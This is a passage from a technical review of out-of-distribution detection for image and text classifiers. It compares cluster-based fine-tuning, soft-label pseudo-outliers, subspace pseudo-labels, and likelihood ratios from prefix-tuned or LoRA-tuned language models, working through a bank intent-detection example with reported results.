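| Vision Transformer, fine-tuned on clusters | 96.7% | 99.9% | 99.1% |

The clusters add about 7 points on CIFAR-100 for both ResNets. The Vision Transformer has the best results, but the table has no row for its original features, so we can't tell how much of its 96.7% comes from the clusters. A second experiment, with 30 ImageNet classes as ID and CLIP as the pretrained network, does include that comparison. Fine-tuning on clusters raised AUROC on six of seven OOD sets, by 0.7 to 5.6 points, and lowered it by 0.6 points on scenes.

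### When clusters cut across real classes

Clusters can differ from real classes by merging whole classes or by mixing parts of several. Merging seems to do little harm. If 10 clusters are similar in size, each has to hold about three of the 30 ImageNet classes. With these classes as ID and photographs of birds as OOD, fine-tuning on 10 clusters gave an AUROC of 99.1%, compared with 98.3% for 20 clusters, 98.9% for 30 clusters and 93.8% without fine-tuning.

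Mixing is probably worse. SCAN put about 12% of the CIFAR-10 images in the wrong cluster, yet the resulting AUROC was 96.7%, not far below the 98.4% that Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan reached with a similar method and true labels. When Cohen and colleagues replaced SCAN with K-means, a simpler algorithm that assigns each image to the nearest of $K$ centres, AUROC for the ResNet-152 rose only from 86.5% to 87.3%. They did not vary the share of misplaced images while holding everything else fixed, so the share at which clusters stop being useful is unknown.

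Misplaced examples also affect the choice of score. Suppose each input has a single feature, and one cluster has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An OOD input at 5 is five standard deviations from the mean. If a tenth of the cluster's members belong to a class around 10, the mean moves to 1 and the standard deviation grows to 3.2. The OOD input is now only 1.3 standard deviations away, and a detector using the Mahalanobis score would accept it. The distance to the nearest training example does not depend on the clusters once the features are fixed. Cohen and colleagues chose the nearest-neighbour score for this reason, although they found that the best score differed between datasets.

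The greater danger for the bank is that the clusters capture the wrong property. If an algorithm groups messages by politeness instead of by request, fine-tuning teaches the network to tell polite messages from rude ones. The detector may then reject a lost-card report in unfamiliar slang and accept a polite restaurant booking. Cohen and colleagues suggest this could also be useful, since a builder who wants to detect unusual colours could steer the clustering towards colour. The clusters must also be equal in size, so with ten clusters, a request type that makes up 30% of the log has to be split across about three, while several rare types share one. Cohen and colleagues expect worse results on such unbalanced data, and they tested only images.

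### When ID labels should matter

Inventing classes is useful only if classes help detection. Du and colleagues, whose cat-breed example appeared in the first section, derived conditions under which true labels help.

They treat every ID image and its altered copies as points in a graph. Without labels, the edge between two points is strong if both are likely to be altered copies of the same image. Labels add edges between points of the same class. They derive the features from the graph so that strongly connected points end up close together, and place each OOD image according to its similarity to the ID images. The detection error is the lowest error of any linear classifier that separates ID from OOD features.

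Let $A$ hold the edges among $N$ ID points without labels, $A_{\text{OI}}$ the edges between OOD and ID points, and $q$ the links from ID points to the labelled classes. With $\|\cdot\|_F$ for the overall size of a matrix, and under the theorem's conditions, labels improve the error bound by at least a positive constant times

$$\Big[1 + \|A_{\text{OI}}\|_F^2\,\big(2N^2 - \|A\|_F^2\big)\Big]\,\|q\|_F^2.$$

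The expression is large when OOD inputs closely resemble ID inputs, when the ID points have few connections without labels, and when the links to the labelled classes are strong. In a simulation with three classes of 40 points, labels cut the error on near-OOD points from 9% to zero. The error on far-OOD points was zero with or without labels. The theorem compares upper bounds on the two errors, so the errors themselves may differ by less.

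Du and colleagues obtained the 12.3-point gain on near-OOD images reported in the first section by training a linear classifier on the features, with random images as OOD examples. Even with labels, AUROC on CIFAR-10 reached only 67.7%, and FPR95 was 91.1%. When they trained the classifier on three quarters of the OOD set itself, labels raised AUROC from 85.9% to 89.0%. Both measurements used OOD data that a bank with only its own log would not have.

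Clusters add edges to the graph as labels do, but the theorem does not cover mixed clusters, which connect data points that have little in common. The results of Cohen and colleagues only partly fit the theorem's prediction that the gain is larger when outliers resemble the training data. For the ResNet-152, clusters added 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on house numbers, as the theory would suggest, but 9.0 on scenes, which look less like CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 does. Still, a bank that expects questions about mortgages has more reason to sort its log into request types than one that expects only restaurant bookings.

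### Soft labels for pseudo-outliers

If the bank has labelled messages, it can make pseudo-outliers and train a classifier with an extra OOD class. A common way to make pseudo-outliers is to replace a phrase in a real request. For example, one phrase-replacement method changed "What documents do I need for the identity check?", a question from a banking dataset, to "What documents do we need for the identity check?" The new question still asks about identity checks, so a hard OOD label contradicts the label of the almost identical original.

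In *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers check 1,000 pseudo-outliers of this kind and found that up to 39% still expressed a known intent, or request type. Their method, ASoul, gives each pseudo-outlier a soft label based on the examples around it.

A network turns every ID message and pseudo-outlier into a vector of length 1, after training on the ID messages to place those with the same intent close together. All the vectors form a graph in which every pair has an edge. Each example $x_j$ also has a starting label $l_p(x_j)$, which puts all probability on its intent or, for a pseudo-outlier, on OOD. The smoothed label of a pseudo-outlier $x$ with vector $z$ is

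$$l_g(x) = \alpha\,l_p(x) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j a_j\,l_p(x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(z\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z\cdot z_k/\tau)},$$

with $\alpha = 0.11$ and $\tau = 0.1$. This average minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the starting labels, so similar examples get similar labels.

Suppose the distorted identity question has five real identity questions near it, each with a similarity $z\cdot z_j$ of 0.9, and one other pseudo-outlier at 0.7. The sum also includes the question itself, at 1. The five real questions together get 64% of the weight, and the smoothed label becomes 57% "identity check" and 43% OOD. If all the nearby examples were pseudo-outliers, the label would stay almost entirely OOD.

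A co-training step then adjusts the label. Two classifiers, $g_1$ and $g_2$, share the same encoder but randomly switch off different units during training, so their predictions differ. Each one learns from a label that includes the other's prediction. For $g_2$, the label is

$$l_s(x) = \beta\,l_g(x) + (1-\beta)\,g_1(x), \qquad \beta = 0.9.$$

If $g_1$ gives the distorted question a probability of 80% for "identity check" and 20% for OOD, $g_2$ trains on targets of 59% and 41%. For a new message, ASoul averages the two predictions. It also learns a centre and a radius for each class, and rejects any message that falls outside the radius of every class or whose most likely class is OOD.

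### Results on intent data

Lang and colleagues tested ASoul on CLINC150, on 20 topics of programming questions from Stack Overflow, and on the 77 intents of Banking77. They treated 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as ID and the rest as OOD. ASoul outputs a decision instead of a score, so they report accuracy and F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

The table gives F1 for the OOD class on Banking77 for four sources of pseudo-outliers, averaged over ten runs. Mixed features are weighted averages of the features of ID messages.

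| Pseudo-outliers | 25% of intents ID, hard labels | 25% of intents ID, soft labels | 75% of intents ID, hard labels | 75% of intents ID, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from a latent space | 9.0% | 13.8% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Sentences from other corpora | 14.9% | 22.1% | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| Distorted phrases | 87.1% | 89.8% | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| Mixed features | 84.9% | 91.5% | 65.6% | 72.6% |

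These percentages depend on the mix of ID and OOD messages. With 25% of the intents as ID, about three quarters of the test messages are OOD, so a detector that rejected everything would have an F1 of about 86%. With 75% as ID, the same detector would have an F1 of about 40%. Overall accuracy, which also counts the ID messages, is more informative in the first case. For mixed features, it rose from 79.4% to 87.4%.

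The source of the pseudo-outliers matters far more than the type of label. All the OOD messages in this test are banking requests, so the classifier learns little about them from sentences in other corpora, however those sentences are labeled. Soft labels helped mixed features more than they helped distorted phrases. Lang and colleagues explain that mixed features are harder pseudo-outliers and overlap with known intents more often.

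Across the three datasets, soft labels raised F1 for the OOD class in 34 of 36 comparisons. Both exceptions used distorted phrases with 75% of the intents as ID. In this setting on Banking77, F1 for the OOD class fell by 2.9 points, while average F1 for the known intents rose from 87.2% to 88.1%. A classifier that learns to partly accept distorted requests may also accept more real OOD messages, so a bank should check F1 for both the OOD class and the known intents.

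It is less clear which part of ASoul produces the gain. On CLINC150, with mixed features and 25% of the intents as ID, F1 for OOD messages was 93.3% with hard labels and 95.4% with the full method. Removing the graph lowered F1 to 94.8%, and removing co-training instead lowered it to 95.3%, so either part alone gives most of the improvement. Spreading a little probability evenly over the intents gave only 93.8%, which suggests that similarity to particular intents matters. However, the version without the graph also lacks the training that groups messages by intent. That training may account for some of the graph's apparent benefit, since similar training gave Cho and colleagues most of their gain with layer ensembles.

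### Subspaces from several noisy guesses

*Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Al Azad, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2025) uses "pseudo-label" to mean a network's prediction of the class of a labelled ID image. Its method, PRISM, makes $M$ such predictions from the same features, each a probability distribution $p_m(x)$ over the $K$ known classes.

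PRISM assumes that the errors in a guess depend only on the true class, not on the individual image. Each guess is then $p_m(x) = A_m f(x)$, where $f(x)$ holds the true class probabilities and the matrix $A_m$ gives the chance of confusing each class with each other class. Stacking the guesses gives $MK$ numbers, but they are all linear combinations of the $K$ numbers in $f(x)$, so the stacked guesses for ID images lie in a $K$-dimensional subspace.

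In an example with two classes and two guesses, the first guess assigns class 1 a probability of 0.9 for images of class 1 and 0.2 for images of class 2, and the second assigns it 0.7 and 0.1. If an image belongs to class 1 with probability $t$, the guesses give class 1 probabilities of $0.2 + 0.7t$ and $0.1 + 0.6t$. An OOD image with guesses of 0.9 and 0.1 fits no value of $t$, because the first requires $t = 1$ and the second $t = 0$. But an OOD image with guesses of 0.9 and 0.7 fits $t = 1$ exactly, so the model does not guarantee that OOD images fall outside the subspace.

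The assumption is doubtful, and Al Azad and colleagues themselves call it debatable. For the bank, it would mean that a vague report of a lost card is no more likely to get a wrong guess than a clear one.

During training, PRISM combines the guesses into a class prediction through matrices $B_m$, which should approach the inverses of the $A_m$. A penalty with weight $\lambda$ measures how much of the stacked vector lies outside the subspace. The proof that the inverses are optimal does not account for PRISM's requirement that the $B_m$ contain no negative numbers. In the example, the inverse of the first matrix has entries of −0.29 and −0.14. An inverse has no negative entries only if each class always gets the same guess and no two classes share one. The final score is the distance from an image's ordinary features to those of the $k$th-nearest training image, so the subspace can help only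 by shaping those features during training.

PRISM's gains over its closest competitor, SNN, are small. SNN also scores by nearest neighbours but uses only the most informative features. Averaged over six OOD sets, PRISM's FPR95 was 14.8% on CIFAR-10, against 15.9% for SNN, and 33.6% on CIFAR-100, against 36.1%. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, PRISM had a slightly better FPR95 (25.9% against 26.6%) but a slightly worse AUROC (94.9% against 95.1%). Neither CIFAR set served as an OOD test for the other, so the results leave out the usual near-OOD comparison.

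Tuning can change the results by much more than these margins. Al Azad and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from six positive values and report results for five of them. Those results imply average FPR95s from 14.8% to 19.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.6% to 40.3% on CIFAR-100. Only two of the five values beat SNN on each dataset, and the headline results use the best one. With a single guess, the subspace fills the whole space and the penalty has no effect, yet FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was still 15.1%. That version classified ID images less accurately (89.5% against 94.6%), so extra guesses may help classification more than detection.

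### OOD data in each method

| Method | ID labels | OOD data in training | Material for pseudo-outliers | OOD data in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters as classes | – | – | – | None described |
| ASoul with mixed features | needed | Pseudo-outliers only | Features of ID messages | None |
| ASoul with distorted phrases | needed | Pseudo-outliers only | ID messages and a pretrained language model | None |
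| ASoul with other corpora | needed | Collected sentences | Text from other sources | None |
| PRISM | needed | – | – | No separate set named; the headline settings were the best on the OOD test sets |

ASoul has the cleanest procedure because Lang and colleagues chose its settings by how well it classified known intents. They used 100 OOD messages to set the thresholds for some competing methods.

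Pretraining can still expose a network to OOD classes that are not counted in the table. Cohen and colleagues did not use ImageNet as an OOD set for CIFAR-10, because their networks had already trained on it. But ImageNet also contains lions, tigers and castles, which are CIFAR-100 classes, so the networks had learned to recognise some of the OOD classes from human labels before the clustering began.

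## Tuning a prefix and scoring by the change in likelihood

A language model can learn from a log of unlabelled messages without first clustering them into classes. The simplest score is then perplexity, but it depends on how common a message's words are in general, so a lost-card report that names an obscure railway station looks unusual even though it is an ordinary banking request. *On Prefix-tuning for Lightweight Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ouyang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how much more probable a message becomes after prefix tuning, which adapts the model to the ID data without changing the model's own weights.

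### What a prefix adds to a frozen model

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, developed the technique for generating text. A language model such as GPT-2 reads a text one token at a time. At each position, every layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, through which later tokens can draw on that position. Let $h_i$ stand for all these vectors at position $i$. Prefix tuning puts $m$ extra positions in front of the text and fills them with trainable numbers from a matrix $P$:

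$$h_i = \begin{cases} P[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ is one of the } m \text{ prefix positions,} \\ \text{LM}(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $z_i$ is the token at position $i$ and LM is the frozen model. Training changes only $P$, but every later token can draw on the prefix, so $P$ affects the probability of the whole text.

A written instruction such as "The following is a message to a bank" also steers the model, but it is limited to the vectors of real words. A builder could instead replace the word embeddings with trained vectors that need not match any word, and let the model compute the layers above. Li and Liang found this too weak. When GPT-2 turned tables of restaurant data into sentences, its BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human-written text) was 69.7 with a full prefix and at most 62.2 with trained embeddings.

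A prefix is small compared with the model. Each prefix position has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each in every one of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, so ten positions hold $10 \times 24 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 = 491{,}520$ numbers, or 0.14% of the model's 345 million parameters. Training these numbers directly was unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller matrix and an auxiliary network that converts it into $P$, and discarded both after training. Longer prefixes can store more but eventually overfit. The best length was 10 for the tables and 200 for summaries of news articles.

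The main advantage of prefix tuning is that it saves storage. If the bank has twenty departments with different kinds of messages, it can keep one language model and twenty prefixes, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would require twenty copies of the model. It can also process messages for different departments in the same batch.

Li and Liang also found that prefix tuning reached a BLEU score of 45.6 on tables from categories missing from the training data, compared with 27.7 for fine-tuning the whole model. Such generalization is useful for text generation but could hurt OOD detection, which needs a prefix that helps much less with unfamiliar text than with familiar text. The result may not carry over to scoring messages, which is a different task from generating sentences from tables.

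### The score with and without the prefix

Ouyang and colleagues call their method PTO. They train a prefix $\theta_{\text{in}}$ on the frozen base version of GPT-2 to maximise the log-likelihood of the ID messages, without using any labels. The score is the likelihood of a message with the prefix divided by its likelihood without it:

$$s(x) = \frac{p(x;\theta_{\text{in}})}{p(x)}, \qquad \log s(x) = \sum_t \big[\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t};\theta_{\text{in}}) - \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big].$$

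Suppose the model gives three messages of equal length the following log-likelihoods.

| Message | With the prefix | Without the prefix | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost card | −20 | −32 | 12 |
| Lost card at an obscure station | −38 | −48 | 10 |
| Restaurant booking | −30 | −28 | −2 |

The frozen model assigns the restaurant booking the highest likelihood of the three. With the prefix, the first lost-card report becomes more likely than the booking, but the one with the station name remains less likely. The station name lowers the log-likelihood by about the same amount with or without the prefix, so its effect largely cancels in the difference, and PTO ranks both reports above the booking. Any threshold between −2 and 10 would separate the reports from the booking.

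The division accounts for most of the benefit. On CLINC150, the voice-assistant requests from earlier sections, PTO had an FPR95 of 27.8%. When Ouyang and colleagues used the same kind of prefix but scored by perplexity, FPR95 was 38.4%, worse than the 32.3% of perplexity under a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. The division requires a second pass through the model for every message.

### Adding labels and OOD examples

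If the bank has labelled its messages, it can train a separate prefix $\theta_y$ for each request type and use the one that fits best:

$$s(x) = \max_y \frac{p(x;\theta_y)}{p(x)}.$$

Each prefix is then easier to train because it only has to model one type of request. Ouyang and colleagues divided 300 prefix positions equally among the labels, which leaves only two for each of the 150 intents in CLINC150. Even so, perplexity on ID validation messages fell from about 20 with a single prefix to about 9. On film reviews with only two labels, positive and negative, it fell only from about 41 to 40. Storage stays the same, but computation increases because a bank with 40 request types would have to score every message 41 times.

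Labels also change what the score measures. In the analysis of outlier exposure, $r$ was the probability that an input is ID, and $c$ was the probability of its most likely class. In the ideal case, a single prefix ranks messages by $r$, while separate prefixes rank them by $rc$ if all classes are equally common. With labels, a message about a payment that fits two request types therefore scores lower than a clear request, even if both certainly come from bank customers.

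If the bank has targeted OOD data, it can train another prefix $\theta_{\text{out}}$ on them and replace the frozen model in the denominator:

$$s(x) = \frac{p(x;\theta_{\text{in}})}{p(x;\theta_{\text{out}})}.$$

A prefix trained on restaurant bookings might raise the booking's log-likelihood from −28 to −22. The booking's log score would then fall from −2 to −8, while the lost-card report's score would hardly change. Training on the 250 OOD messages that CLINC150 supplies for this purpose raised AUROC from 92.8% to 95.4%, compared with 94.3% from using labels. The two extensions can be combined by dividing the message's highest likelihood under any class prefix by its likelihood under the OOD prefix.

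### What the Bayes argument assumes

Ouyang and colleagues justify the score with Bayes' rule, $p(\text{ID} \mid x) = p(x \mid \text{ID})\,p(\text{ID})/p(x)$. They use the likelihood with the prefix to estimate $p(x \mid \text{ID})$. They use the frozen model's likelihood to estimate $p(x)$, since GPT-2 was trained on a large and varied body of text. The score would then be proportional to the probability that a message is ID.

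However, the $p(x)$ in the formula has to describe the messages that the detector receives, and GPT-2 models text from the web. If 82% of incoming messages are ID, as in the CLINC150 test set, then $p(x)$ is at least $0.82\,p(x \mid \text{ID})$, and the ratio $p(x \mid \text{ID})/p(x)$ cannot exceed 1.22. With GPT-2 supplying $p(x)$, the ratio for the lost-card report is $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, and multiplying it by 0.82 gives more than 130,000, which cannot be a probability.

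PTO's ranking would be ideal if the frozen model's distribution were a mixture of the ID data and the later OOD inputs, in any proportion that includes some OOD. This condition is much weaker than the one needed for correct probabilities. PTO therefore assumes that later OOD inputs resemble general text, and near-OOD messages violate this assumption. Suppose a question about remortgaging a house has a log-likelihood of −24 with the prefix and only −33 without it, because short messages to banks are rare on the web. Its log score is 9, close to the 12 of the lost-card report. If the true OOD source is customers with mortgages, and they write such a message with a log-probability of −21, a comparison with that source would give −3 and reject the message.

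Ouyang and colleagues reason that a prefix that raises the likelihood of ID sentences must lower that of OOD sentences, because the likelihoods of all possible texts sum to one. The total likelihood of OOD sentences must indeed fall, but an individual OOD sentence can still become more likely.

| Text | Without the prefix | With the prefix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-card report | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
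| Restaurant booking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| News article | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Poem | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The booking becomes twice as likely even though both columns of probabilities sum to one. This is plausible in a real model, because a prefix trained on banking messages also learns that messages are short, polite and written in the first person, and restaurant bookings share these properties. Lower probabilities for news articles and poems can offset the increase. The detector still works here if the threshold lies between 2 and 4. PTO therefore only needs OOD messages to gain less than ID messages do, but neither the fact that probabilities sum to one nor Bayes' rule guarantees this.

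### Results on two datasets

Ouyang and colleagues tested one semantic shift and one background shift. The semantic shift used CLINC150, with 4,500 ID and 1,000 OOD test messages. The background shift used long IMDB film reviews as ID and Yelp business reviews as OOD. The table gives averages over five runs. Its first four methods use neither ID labels nor OOD examples in training.

| Method | CLINC150, AUROC | CLINC150, FPR95 | IMDB against Yelp, AUROC | IMDB against Yelp, FPR95 |
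|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT adapted to the ID text, Mahalanobis features | 83.7% | 62.9% | 97.4% | 9.2% |
| Perplexity, fully fine-tuned GPT-2 | 90.7% | 32.3% | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of two small LSTM models | 90.2% | 37.1% | 90.8% | 40.5% |
| PTO | 92.8% | 27.8% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| BERT classifier, Mahalanobis distance | 97.4% | 10.5% | 97.0% | 11.7% |
| BERT classifier, energy score | 97.6% | 10.2% | 76.5% | 53.8% |
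| BERT classifier, energy margin loss with OOD examples | 98.1% | 8.2% | – | – |
| PTO with labels | 94.3% | – | 99.6% | 2.0% |
| PTO with labels and OOD examples | 96.7% | 17.6% | – | – |

PTO is the best of the four methods that need only unlabelled ID text. Its lead is clearest on the reviews, where it accepts 2.8% of the OOD inputs, compared with 9.2% for the best competitor. The classifier's energy score does badly there, which fits the first section's finding that classifier confidence mostly fails to detect background shift.

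On CLINC150, the classifiers are clearly better. PTO with labels and OOD examples accepts 176 of the 1,000 OOD messages, while a BERT classifier trained on the same kinds of data accepts 82. A BERT classifier trained without OOD examples accepts about 105. Ouyang and colleagues describe PTO as competitive on semantic shift, which is fair for AUROC but overstates its FPR95 results. Switching to the larger, medium version of GPT-2 lowered PTO's FPR95 from 17.6% to 14.8%.

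Ouyang and colleagues count 10 million trained parameters for PTO and 20 million with the OOD prefix, against 110 million for BERT. The stored prefix should be smaller. With 300 positions, 12 layers and two vectors of 768 numbers per position in each layer, it holds about 5.5 million numbers. The rest of the 10 million probably belongs to an auxiliary network like the one Li and Liang discard after training.

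### Weak points in the comparison

Ouyang and colleagues used OOD data to tune even the "unsupervised" methods. They chose every method's settings, and when to stop training, by AUROC on validation sets that contained OOD inputs. The validation set for the reviews included 10,000 from Yelp, the same source as the OOD test set, and the one for CLINC150 contained 100 OOD messages. This matters for PTO because its prefix length has to be chosen, and the researchers tried seven lengths from 10 to 500. They tuned the competing methods the same way, so the ranking may well hold under a stricter procedure. But a bank with only ID messages could not tune PTO this way and should not expect an FPR95 of 2.8%.

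The comparison also doesn't show whether the prefix is useful. The competing likelihood ratio comes from two LSTMs, an older and much weaker type of language model. One was trained on ID sentences and the other on sentences with half their words replaced by random ones. Fine-tuning all of GPT-2 and dividing its likelihood by that of the frozen GPT-2 would show directly how much accuracy PTO loses or gains by training only a prefix.

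Length may have helped PTO on the reviews, because its log score is a sum over tokens, while perplexity is an average. If a prefix raised every token's log-probability by 0.1 in any text, a 250-token review would score 25 and a 130-token review would score 13. IMDB reviews tend to be longer than Yelp reviews, so this effect would favour IMDB, the ID set. It would hurt detection for a bank whose customers send short banking requests and long complaints about other matters. The LSTM ratio did far worse on the same reviews, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation. However, Ouyang and colleagues do not report a version of the score averaged over tokens.

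In the paper's analysis of CLINC150, many of PTO's errors come from the opening words. "Can you" begins 6.1% of ID messages and 6.6% of OOD messages, and "what is" begins 4.5% and 5.9%. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it scores these words before it has seen what the message is about, and the prefix raises their probability whether the message is ID or OOD. If the prefix adds 3 to the log probability of each of the first two words of "can you book a table for tonight" and subtracts 0.5 from each of the other five, the log score is 3.5, and the detector may accept the message. An OOD prefix should remove much of this error, because it learns the same openings and their effect cancels in the ratio. This may be one reason 250 OOD messages helped more than 15,000 labels.

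### Likelihood ratios from fine-tuned models

In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a large language model on ID text without a prefix, then compare the likelihoods that the fine-tuned and original models assign to a text. Many developers already have both models, so they can use the detector without further training. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier researchers tried the ratio of these likelihoods with GPT-2 in 2022 and found that it performed worse than a contrastive method. The newer experiments used versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

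They invert the ratio, putting the original model on top, so that a high value means OOD. They also interpret the ratio differently, treating the original model as an "OOD proxy", a stand-in for the unknown distribution of OOD inputs. This makes PTO's assumption more explicit, because the ratio works only to the extent that later OOD inputs resemble general language.

For most experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. At rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. The table gives AUROC for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The first three rows cover requests to assistants. In the other rows, the model trained only on legitimate messages and had to detect spam.

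| Data | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| Snips | 91.2% | 99.3% |
| CLINC150 | 82.1% | 91.7% |
| Enron emails | 72.1% | 99.1% |
| LingSpam emails | 55.2% | 96.7% |
| SpamAssassin emails | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| SMS messages | 96.0% | 86.6% |

The ratio usually detects outliers better than the likelihood alone, often by a wide margin, but it does clearly worse on SMS spam, where senders deliberately misspell words to get past filters. These messages are improbable both before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of a spam message from −80 to −76 and that of a friend's message from −31 to −27, both gain 4, so the ratio cannot separate them, although the likelihood alone easily can. The division cancels the effect of rare strings, both when their rarity is harmless, as with the railway station, and when it is informative, as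 with a misspelled prize offer. The larger Llama model did even worse on the spam messages, at 81.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a second model on spam and used it in place of the original, which raised AUROC on SMS messages to 100%. This is the same idea as PTO's OOD prefix, and it also needs targeted OOD data.

Separating newsgroup posts (ID) from short film reviews (far-OOD) is too easy a test to distinguish good detectors from each other. The likelihood ratio reached an AUROC of 100%, but so did an earlier method that measures distances between the features of a pretrained RoBERTa without any fine-tuning. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.8%, because a long post has a lower total likelihood than a short sentence. The ratio is also a sum, so the length of the posts may have helped it.

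On CLINC150, a Mahalanobis detector with ID labels reached an AUROC of 98.2%, against 91.7% for the likelihood ratio, and an FPR95 of 9.2% against 38.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the dataset's 150 intents, which give a method with labels a lot to learn from. On Snips, where five intents were ID, the ratio beat the method with labels (99.3% against 97.8%). Model size made little difference on CLINC150. The version with 13 billion parameters reached 91.5%, and PTO had reported 92.8% with the base GPT-2, which is about a fiftieth of the size of the smaller Llama. The two experiments used different procedures, so the comparison with PTO does not show that a prefix beats LoRA, but it gives no sign that a bank needs a very large model to use this score.

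Short questions are also difficult because they contain few tokens to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer each question and scored the answer as well. An odd answer can reveal that a question is OOD. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, a model specialised in mathematics calculated the percentage of states that have them and ended with "The answer is: 30".

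It is hard to know in advance whether to score the question, the answer given the question, or the answer alone. With mathematics problems as ID and general yes-or-no questions as OOD, the ratio for the question had an AUROC of 13.0%, and the ratio for the answer given the question had 75.1%. For a model specialised in law, with the same OOD questions, the ratio for the answer given the question had only 13.1%, while the ratio for the answer alone had 88.8%. Zhang and colleagues favour scoring the answer alone, which they describe as consistently better than chance, though their full results include a larger mathematics model for which it had an AUROC of 49.6%. Someone building a detector would need OOD questions to check the choice.

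### Prefixes compared with other ways of tuning

Language models trained as classifiers can also detect OOD inputs, which allows a more direct comparison of tuning methods. Cho, Park and colleagues (*Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, 2023) trained GPT-family models on labelled requests and used the energy score. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, prefix tuning and adapters (small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model). The table gives AUROC when each of the three lighter methods trains about 1% as many parameters as the model has. For Banking77, a quarter of the request types were ID and the rest were near-OOD.

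| Tuning method | CLINC150, GPT-2 small | CLINC150, GPT-Neo | CLINC150, GPT-J | Banking77, GPT-2 small | Banking77, GPT-Neo | Banking77, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 83.0% | 89.4% | 91.9% | 73.0% | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.8% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 90.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| LoRA | 96.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 91.4% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| Adapters | 95.8% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 91.3% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
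| Prefix tuning | 97.0% | 89.0% | 98.6% | 92.1% | 89.7% | 94.4% |

Prefix tuning is as good as the other methods on GPT-2 and GPT-J but falls far behind on GPT-Neo. Its AUROC on Banking77 with GPT-Neo dropped to about 81% when the prefix was smaller. Cho and colleagues report that prefix tuning fluctuated severely during training, while LoRA was the most stable. All the lightweight methods matched or beat full fine-tuning on Banking77 with GPT-J, so a good detector does not require training every weight.

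The results in the first column also suggest that, if the bank has labels, a prefix may be more useful inside a classifier than in a likelihood ratio. A prefix-tuned GPT-2 classifier with the energy score reached 97.0% on CLINC150 without any OOD examples, while PTO with labels and 250 OOD examples reached 96.7% on the same base model. Ouyang and colleagues got only 92.4% with their own prefix-tuned classifier and the energy score, but theirs had to predict the name of the intent in a fixed sentence template, which they suspected was a handicap. The classifier also needs only one pass per message, however many request types there are.

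The best score may depend on model size. On GPT-2 small tuned with LoRA, Cho and colleagues found that cosine similarity to the nearest training example reached an AUROC of 76.3% on CLINC150, against 95.8% for the energy score. On GPT-J, the figures were 98.2% and 98.5%. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) found in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that a simple cosine-distance detector beat the others they tested on large language models fine-tuned to generate their answers. The two results are compatible if larger models produce better features.

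Later work gives less reason to choose prefix tuning for a new model. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 on three classification tasks with one training example per class. With Llama 2, prefix tuning classified 5.6% of the emotion examples correctly, compared with 36.2% for LoRA. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries, prefix tuning reached 61.3% and LoRA 90.1%. With Qwen2.5, prefix tuning scored 6 to 9 points below LoRA.

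They trace the problem to the way attention shares out its weight. Let $o_i$ be the output of an attention layer at position $i$ without a prefix, and $\alpha_i$ the share of attention that goes to the prefix. With the prefix, the output becomes

$$o_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\,o_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector of prefix position $j$ and the shares $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to $\alpha_i$. Whatever the prefix contributes, it takes away from the text. If attention were spread evenly, a prefix of 32 positions would take 80% of it after an 8-token message and 3% after 1,000 tokens. The prefix can therefore drown out a short input and have little effect on a long one.

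The proposed remedy removes the prefix from this competition by leaving $o_i$ unchanged and adding a separate trained term that depends on the current token. Accuracy with Llama 2 rose to 45.2% on emotions and 92.7% on DBpedia, higher than with LoRA on both.

These experiments do not test OOD detection. The "OOD" results that Wang and colleagues report measure accuracy on a new task after training on another. One example per class is also far less data than the 15,000 messages that PTO had for CLINC150, and PTO did very well on long film reviews with a prefix of a few hundred positions. Still, the finding is a reason to expect trouble with a prefix on a modern model, especially if messages vary greatly in length. The likelihood ratio does not require prefix tuning, so a bank starting now could compute it with LoRA.

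### Robust prefixes and prompts for image models

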